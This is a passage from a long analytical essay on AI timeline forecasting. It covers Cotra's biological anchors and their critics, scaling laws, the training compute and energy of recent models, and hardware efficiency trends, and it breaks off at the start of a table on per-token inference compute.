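The genome anchor is based on the size of human DNA, which holds under a billion bytes. If the genome is a compact recipe for a brain that can learn, training has far fewer numbers to set and so needs fewer examples. Each example is long, though, because the feedback in evolution comes from whole lives.

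The evolution anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of every animal since neurons appeared. Nearly all of these animals were tiny worms. If about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and each performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, half a billion years of evolution comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. (A 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, prints 10⁴⁵, which looks like a slip.)

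Cotra turned each anchor into a spread of probabilities and mixed the spreads by weight. The weights add up to 90 percent, and the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that none of these amounts is enough. To get a date, the model compares the mixture with what a developer could afford in a given year:

**affordable effective FLOP = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms**

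Better algorithms count as extra FLOP because they achieve more with the same computation. The probability that transformative AI is feasible by a given year is the share of the mixture that falls within the amount of FLOP affordable by then. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 account of the report, this gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

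### Does biology constrain engineers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his objection as a series of imaginary conversations, beginning with Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. One of the arguments uses the brain's 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that nobody would predict the arrival of AGI from the date when engineers learn to supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky thinks evolution and engineers also use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed is no guide to the amount engineers will need.

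Yudkowsky also argues that the requirement depends on what designers know. Someone who understood intelligence well could build it with modest computing power, while a designer with no understanding might need enough to rerun evolution. On this view, the date of human-level AI depends on when people make discoveries, which can't be predicted from FLOP estimates.

Defenders of the anchors reply that the figures are meant as rough bounds. They argue that the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP is useful as an upper bound, even if no engineer would ever use that much computation. If natural selection produced human intelligence with that much, gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks by many small adjustments) should be able to do it with less, because it is a much more efficient search.

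This is a reasonable argument for an upper bound, but the true requirement could be higher. The estimate counts the computation in animals' brains but not their environment, which a simulation would have to supply in some form. Evolution may also have been lucky. Observers can only exist on planets where intelligence evolved, so our own history could have taken unusually little computation.

A harder problem for the reply is that an upper bound can't also be a central estimate. If people will probably find a method that needs less compute than the anchors suggest, the most likely date for human-level AI is earlier than the anchors imply. Yudkowsky expected it well before the 2050s for roughly this reason.

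### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026 the median of 2052 looked about twenty years too late to most forecasters, and Cotra had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to one input. Its numbers come from a 2025 review by John Crox of a later model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's to include AI speeding up its own development. Crox compared the forecasts with data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training:

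| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the forecast total divided by 1.3. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, which is impressive given how much data centres have grown. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, and this explains part of the smaller gap. Algorithms explain about three quarters of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude.

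Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year from 2020, it would cover that distance in 22 years, by 2042. Cotra's median was later because she expected growth to slow after an early surge in spending. At a factor of 10.7 a year, it would take 12 years, or 13 if only the rate of algorithmic progress is corrected. Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured rates and got AGI in 2030.

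Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress rested mostly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. The last program needed 44 times less training computation than the first to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't tune for it directly as they can for a narrow test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is plenty of room for improvement, than on old benchmarks like the one in the study.

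Removing all the anchors except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days changes the forecast surprisingly little, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. This makes the model look robust, but it could also be luck.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that the short-horizon anchor has failed, since AI systems now handle tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. I don't think this follows, because Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback during *training*, not the length of the tasks a trained system can do. Language models get most of their training feedback one token at a time, yet they learned to do hours of work. This suggests that long horizons in training may be less necessary than Cotra feared.

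According to the retrospective, no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, so the event Yudkowsky expected to break the forecast hasn't happened. But he was right about the direction of the error. A threefold gain each year multiplies to about 700-fold over six years, so engineers' growing knowledge did greatly reduce the compute required. The reduction came from many improvements that Cotra could have captured with a trend line if she had used the right trend.

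### Scaling laws instead of brains

Another group of estimates drops biology and extrapolates from AI systems themselves. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a network will do from its size and the amount of data. The usual measure is loss, the network's average surprise at the next token of text it hasn't seen. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study fitted this one:

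**loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28**

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what someone will write next. The other two terms measure how far the network falls short of a perfect predictor. Every tenfold increase in computation cuts that shortfall by about 30 percent, if the developer divides the computation well between network size and training data.

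Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, turns such a law into a requirement for human-level work. Imagine a judge reading a text and trying to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The shortfall is the amount of evidence an ideal judge gains, on average, from each token. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs:

**tokens needed = ln 10 ÷ shortfall**

For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives a shortfall of 0.22, so an ideal judge would distinguish its text from human writing after about 10 tokens. A model whose text stayed indistinguishable for the length of a research paper could presumably do the reasoning needed to write one. Epoch treats the training compute needed to reach that length as an upper bound, since a system might do useful research without imitating human papers perfectly.

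The trouble is how strongly the answer depends on the judge and the length of the text:

| Text to pass | Judge | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | ideal | about 10³⁷ FLOP |
| 1,000 tokens | needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge | about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge | about 10³⁷ FLOP |

Changing either assumption by a factor of ten changes the compute required by a factor of three million. The calculation also extrapolates a formula fitted to training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP by as many as thirteen orders of magnitude. It doesn't require guessing how the brain works, but its range of estimates is about as wide as that of Cotra's neural network anchors.

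Some forecasters now skip the FLOP requirement. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, instead extrapolates the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This still requires a threshold, the task length at which AI could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo lowered his from three years to one year because a new Claude model impressed him. The method therefore replaces a guess about computation with a guess about task length, but it has the advantage that anyone can track how close AI is to the threshold.

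### What real training runs use

Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so most public figures are estimates. One of the best documented is for GPT-4, from 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites leaked data showing that OpenAI used around 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit rating of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and draws up to 400 watts. At a third of peak speed:

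- computation: 25,000 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × 8.2 × 10⁶ seconds = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- power of the chips: 25,000 × 400 watts = 10 megawatts
- energy of the chips: 10 megawatts × 95 days = 23 gigawatt-hours

Cooling, networking and the rest of the servers would add to this, perhaps doubling it.

Each new GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the last, which would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users. Researchers had also found ways to improve a model with less computation. The largest run for which Epoch had published an estimate in 2025 was xAI's Grok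 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that these included models at the frontier of AI ability. He credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. The total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

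To make these runs comparable, the table gives the energy each would take on the Rubin data centre described earlier, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, spread over 90 days.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime figure | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 1 | 0.43 GWh | 0.2 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 9 GWh | 4 MW |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 100 | under 43 GWh | under 20 MW |
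| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 220 GWh | 100 MW |
| A run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 430 GWh | 200 MW |

Models that now produce new mathematics and do long programming jobs were trained with no more than about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the lifetime figure. That is much closer to the lifetime anchor than to the neural network anchors, to which Cotra gave most of her weight. But those anchors are measured in FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, which is still four thousand times below the short-horizon anchor. If models not much larger than these turn out to be fully human-level, nearly all of Cotra's anchors were too high. That would be a second reason her forecast was too late, and one the retrospectives couldn't yet measure.

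### A requirement that keeps falling

Small experiments show how quickly the computing time for a fixed training task can fall. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup from 82 separate improvements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each one percent of speedup took around 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's working time. Part of the speedup came from using the chips better, which saves time and energy without reducing the number of FLOP.

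The newest evidence on the largest models is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. It reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how well they predict text, on the company's own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

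A scaling law with fixed algorithms would predict the opposite, because each further tenfold increase in computation produces a smaller drop in loss. Something other than a steady increase in computation must have changed, but the faster fall doesn't have to come from better algorithms alone. OpenAI credits long-term investment in both research and computation, with a smaller contribution from AI automating the work. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with computing power it already had. In that case, the fall would speed up sharply but only temporarily.

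The bend could also be partly an artifact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that measurement explained the curve's shape. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Converting the loss into a saving in FLOP requires knowing how much computation each model used and where the floor is, and OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor.

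Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers for four OpenAI models:

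| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but ranks third on ability, behind o1 and o3, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This counts against the Direct Approach, which derives its compute requirement from pretraining loss alone. It also means that developers can use less compute in training by having a model reason for longer, which takes more compute each time someone uses it.

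### The energy it takes to raise a person

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the electricity used by AI by saying that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, called this a staunch defence of the cost of AI training. The human side of the comparison is a short calculation. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours:

- brain: 20 watts × 175,000 hours = 3.5 megawatt-hours
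- whole body: 100 watts × 175,000 hours = 17.5 megawatt-hours

The chips that trained GPT-4 used about 23,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 6,500 brains or 1,300 whole bodies use in twenty years. Even a machine that learned as efficiently as a child, needing only the 10²⁴ FLOP of the lifetime anchor, would use about 430 megawatt-hours on Rubin chips. A brain uses 5.6 megawatt-hours over the billion seconds that the anchor assumes.

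Altman's comparison favors AI more than these ratios suggest, because a developer can train a model once and copy it for millions of users at almost no cost, while each person has to learn to read separately. If 1,300 copies each did the work of one adult, the training energy per copy would match that of a human body. The comparison leaves out the electricity needed to run the copies after training and the food that adults need.

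The comparison also depends on what is counted. The 100 watts covers the energy in a child's food but not the farming, heating, transport and schools. The average American accounts for roughly 80 megawatt-hours of energy a year from all sources, or 1,600 over twenty years, and on that basis GPT-4's chips used as much as about 14 American upbringings. A full count for GPT-4 would also be higher, because it would include failed experiments, chip manufacturing and the rest of the data centre. And most of the energy in an upbringing isn't spent on training, since children would need food and warm houses even if they never did a job that a machine could do.

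A baby and a language model both benefit from evolution, the baby by inheriting its results and the model by learning from text that people wrote. If the energy evolution used is added to the human side of the comparison, as some people would do, it should be added to the model's side too, along with the energy used by the billions of brains whose work the model learns from.

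## Hardware trends and the dates drawn from them

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and better algorithms, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had used hardware trends alone. Either way, a short calculation turns a requirement into a date:

**years to wait = log (amount required ÷ amount available now) ÷ log (growth factor per year)**

When growth is fast, the date depends surprisingly little on the requirement. Suppose AGI needs a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, so the gap is a factor of 20. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate:

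- 10²⁸ FLOP: log 20 ÷ log 5 = 1.9 years, or about mid-2027
- 10²⁹ FLOP: log 200 ÷ log 5 = 3.3 years, or late 2028

A tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by only 17 months, so even a range four orders of magnitude wide, like Carlsmith's for the brain, corresponds to a spread of less than six years in the date.

The example assumes that the growth continues, though most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than Grok 4. The date also depends heavily on the choice of trend. The computing power that a dollar buys grows by about 49 percent a year, so on that trend a tenfold error shifts the date by almost six years, and an error of four orders of magnitude shifts it by 23.

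### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec changed his forecast several times. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back at the successive versions:

| Time of forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | late 1990s |
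| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The date moved by more than 45 years, mostly because Moravec assumed a smaller budget. In 1974 he calculated that transistors became 100 times cheaper every decade. At that rate, raising the computing requirement from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds ten years, while cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than thirty. He had first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but gradually accepted that nobody would pay for one. Until about 1990, AI and robotics researchers were still using machines with a millionth of the computing power in his 1974 estimate, because falling prices had given them cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

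The 2010 date that Yudkowsky criticised was Moravec's estimate for a supercomputer. Hardware that met Moravec's requirement from the 1980s arrived early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. Nothing close to human intelligence followed. Moravec's explanation was that AI researchers didn't have access to such machines. For this reason, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, had based the date for human-level performance on when cheap computers would be powerful enough.

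The forecast for cheap computers has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit that weights each operation by its precision in bits. That is about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, very close to Moravec's 10¹⁴ and a few years ahead of his date. The comparison slightly favors the forecast because it leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer and because a GPU's arithmetic is less flexible than the general-purpose instructions Moravec counted.

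Kurzweil's hardware forecast was less accurate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. In 2025 it bought about a hundredth of that, and if the amount grows 49 percent a year, it will reach 10¹⁶ in about 2037. But he also overestimated the computing power required, and the two errors largely cancel because $1,000 of chips now provides roughly the corrected figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

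Kurzweil also predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, which remains possible. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gives almost the same year. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil based his date on training compute. A $1,000 machine running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take about 30,000 years to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The systems behind AI's progress so far have needed data centres, although both men may turn out to have named roughly the right decade.

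### Four trends that people confuse

Moore's law describes how many transistors manufacturers can fit on a chip. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that Intel's Gordon Moore observed the number available for the same price doubling about every two years. The law is about components, so it doesn't directly give a computer's speed or power consumption. It has slowed. Slides from a 2026 talk at Stanford show the time between generations of chip technology increasing. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank in proportion, a chip would hold 1.6 times as many transistors per unit of area, whereas Moore's law would require about 180 times as many. Manufacturers can still add transistors by stacking them in layers.

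Koomey's law describes the growth in operations per joule. In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the energy needed for one operation had halved every 1.57 years since the 1940s, which makes computers 83 times as efficient each decade. After 2000 the halving time lengthened to about 2.7 years, a 13-fold gain each decade, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Chips designed for AI have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that their efficiency doubled every two years.

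Operations per dollar depend on chip prices as well as engineering, and improve unevenly. Epoch AI found that they changed little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. Growth averaged 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Total installed computing power grows much faster than any of these, because companies keep buying more chips. Epoch AI measures it in "H100 equivalents", after the NVIDIA chip that dominated AI in 2023. One H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, the same as Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received about 15 million H100 equivalents by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, which would bring the stock to almost 40 million by late 2026.

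| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of a chip | 1.2 times | 4 years | 14 years |
| Operations per joule, leading AI chips | 1.4 times | 2 years | 7 years |
| Operations per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.7 years | 6 years |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.5 years |
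| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 5 months | 1.4 years |

The last column is also the delay that a tenfold underestimate of the requirement would cause.

The largest data centre is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000. At peak, Colossus 2 performs about 1.5 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that matching one brain would take more than 10²¹, so by his estimate this one site very likely has enough computing power. The record may grow more slowly from here, since Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold it in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100 equivalents, which implies a doubling time of almost eleven months.

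### Cost, the grid and robots

Operations per dollar matter most for the cost of running AGI. Ho and colleagues give the example of an H100 that sold for $30,000 in 2023. Running it at its full 700 watts for five years, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000, a tenth of the purchase price. If chips keep getting cheaper faster than they become more energy-efficient, electricity's share of the total cost will grow and eventually limit how far the price of computation can fall.

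The total electricity that AI chips need rises when computing capacity grows faster than efficiency. Capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and efficiency by 1.4, so power demand should grow by a factor of about 1.9. Data from individual sites and companies fit this pattern. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power grows by a factor of 2.3, which implies that efficiency improves by about 43 percent a year. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year.

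AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State uses. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, and companies can build a site of that size in about two years. In an earlier study, Epoch AI projected that the largest AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if its electricity demand kept doubling every year.

The computing power of a robot that carries its own computer depends on operations per joule. A data centre can get ten times the computing power by installing ten times as many chips, but a robot that did the same would need ten times the electricity and have to shed ten times the heat. Starting from the Rubin data centre's 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, running 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts requires a 31-fold improvement, which takes about ten years at 40 percent a year. If the requirement is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it takes 17 years. A tenfold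 error in the requirement therefore changes the date for a robot by about seven years, though it hardly changes the date for a data centre.

### Why efficiency gains have slowed

Koomey's law slowed after 2000 mainly because Dennard scaling ended. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to shrink a transistor without increasing the heat from each square millimetre of chip. If engineers halve all of a transistor's dimensions, they can also halve its voltage and current. It then uses a quarter of the power, and four transistors fit where one did before. Each also switches twice as fast, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy.

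This stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor never turns off completely. At room temperature, a conventional one needs a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts to cut its current tenfold, so if the operating voltage is too low, the transistor leaks almost as much current when off as it carries when on. Ho and colleagues report that leakage grew from about 0.01 percent of the power used for switching to about 10 percent as features shrank from 1,000 to 100 nanometres. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, greatly reduced leakage in the 2010s, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts. With the voltage fixed, halving a transistor's dimensions only halves the energy it uses per switch.

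Wires have improved even less. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance, and the capacitance per centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. Smaller transistors make wires shorter, but don't make each centimetre cheaper to use. Moving data therefore takes a growing share of a chip's energy. In Ho and colleagues' illustrative figures for current hardware:

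- a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules
- sending a 16-bit number across the chip takes about 9,600, or 64 times as much
- reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80,000, or more than 500 times as much

Memory speed is also falling behind arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the arithmetic speed of AI chips, measured in FLOP/s, doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled about every four. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth less than sixfold, so a program has to do more arithmetic on each number it reads from memory to keep the chip busy.

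### How far conventional chips can go

CMOS is the technology behind almost all of today's processors. To estimate its limit, Ho and colleagues added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

**energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per metre × length × voltage²**

They gave each quantity a range. An optimised 4-bit operation might switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and each switch might take 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which is well above the Landauer limit because the bits have to be reliable. The wires might be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long and run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Taking the middle of every range on a logarithmic scale gives:

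- transistors: 300 × 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules
- wires: 300 × 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.06 = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

The total is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or nearly 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about half that, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because they drew random values from the ranges many times, and in a typical draw the value for either the transistors or the wires was well above the middle of its range.

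If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, the ceiling is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years, so the trend could continue into the late 2030s.

At that ceiling, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 3.4 watts, less than a fifth of the brain's power, and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take about 340 watts. These figures are optimistic because they cover only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits and leave out moving data to and from main memory. However, the estimate applies only to conventional digital chips, which excludes reversible logic, optical connections, analog circuits and designs that compute inside the memory, as many brain-inspired chips do.

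### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the end is much closer. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, begins with the difficulty of moving data. A processor has to bring data from distant places to the circuits that work on it, and larger memories are slower because they are further away. Engineers could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, he writes, but no memory could deliver data fast enough to keep up.

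Dettmers's next premise is that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, AI got some of that growth from GPUs, which were also improving exponentially. He argues that this improvement ended around 2018, when performance per dollar peaked. Manufacturers then made one-time gains by adding features such as faster memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, and by cutting precision from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He thinks precision can't be cut much further. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving AI "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He concludes that AGI, which he defines to include physical work, will never happen.

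Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied that developers leave most of their existing hardware's computing capacity unused. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Recent training runs, including those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20 percent of the chips' peak FLOP/s, and inference often stays below 10 percent. At 20 percent utilization, the training energy figures given earlier for 40 percent would double. Fu also argued that existing models did not yet reflect the newest hardware, because developers had trained them on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to show results.

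The first part of this reply is weaker than it sounds. Even raising training utilization from 20 percent to 100 percent, a level no real program reaches, would give only a fivefold gain, the same as one year of recent growth in training compute. Low utilization also results partly from the problem Dettmers describes, since a chip that generates text often has to wait for memory. Serving many users at once reduces the waiting, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

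Fu and Dettmers debated on The MAD Podcast in January 2026. According to the notes for the episode, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could now help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well software uses a chip. That matters for his utilization argument because AI could do some of the work of recovering the wasted capacity. Dettmers was also enthusiastic about agents and advised people to use them or be left behind.

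### The evidence from 2026

Dettmers's claim about GPUs is the easiest to check, and it looks wrong. By Epoch AI's measure, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. The measure weights operations by their precision, so lowering precision alone wouldn't produce that gain. Energy efficiency has also improved. NVIDIA's H100 performs three or four times as many 16-bit operations per joule as its V100 from 2017, even though the V100 already had matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory.

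He was right that most growth in computing power now comes from buying more hardware. When his essay appeared, the largest data centre had 370,000 H100 equivalents. That record quadrupled in the following year, mainly because companies spent more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year.

Some evidence supports Fu's broader point that peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to what hardware can deliver. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Newer chips and systems do more than their ratings suggest. This fits Dettmers's view that rack-level improvements could continue for a while longer, but not his view that the chips themselves could improve little further.

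AI ability didn't reach the plateau that Dettmers suspected at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026. Most of Anthropic's models that year used less training compute than Grok 4, so progress wouldn't have stopped immediately even if hardware had stopped improving. Dettmers had warned that better software could turn the AI companies' expensive hardware into a liability.

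The larger gap in his argument is that he never says how much computing power AGI needs. Hardware limits rule out AGI only if it needs more computing power than they allow, and an H100 already matches Carlsmith's central estimate for running a brain-like system. His doubts about robots rest mostly on the cost of collecting data from the physical world, which is a separate problem from GPU efficiency.

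His prediction about scaling extends to the end of 2027, so it could still come true in a weaker form. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost $150 billion in four years. Few companies could pay that, so growth in training compute would have to slow towards the rate at which chips and algorithms improve. If only chips kept improving, a tenfold error in the estimate of the compute AGI needs would move its predicted date by about six years instead of 17 months.

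## What current AI systems use to do human work

AI systems already do some jobs that only people could do a few years ago, including long programming tasks and original mathematics. The computing power a system used to do one of these jobs was enough for that job, so nobody has to estimate a sufficient amount from neurons or synapses. For a language model, the amount depends mainly on the model's size and how fast it writes.

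### Computation per token

As with GPT-3, running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, plus the cost of attention:

**FLOP/s of one agent = (2 × active parameters + attention cost) × tokens per second**

Many large models are divided into parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6, a model that Moonshot lets anyone download, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. At two FLOP per parameter, computing with those 32 billion takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

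The attention cost comes from relating each new token to the earlier ones, so it grows with the context, which is all the text the model has in view. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the formula:

**attention FLOP per token = 2 × (*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) × context length × heads × layers**

The model compares the new token with each earlier token using lists of *d*ₖ numbers, then gathers information from the earlier tokens using lists of *d*ᵥ numbers. It does this in several parallel "heads" in every layer. Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads and 61 layers, and each list has about 512 numbers when the model generates text. Each token of context therefore adds 2 × (512 + 512) × 64 × 61, or about 8 million, FLOP to the computation needed for the next token.

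The table assumes 35 tokens per second, roughly the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept.

| Context | FLOP per token, parameters | FLOP per token, attention | One agent at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
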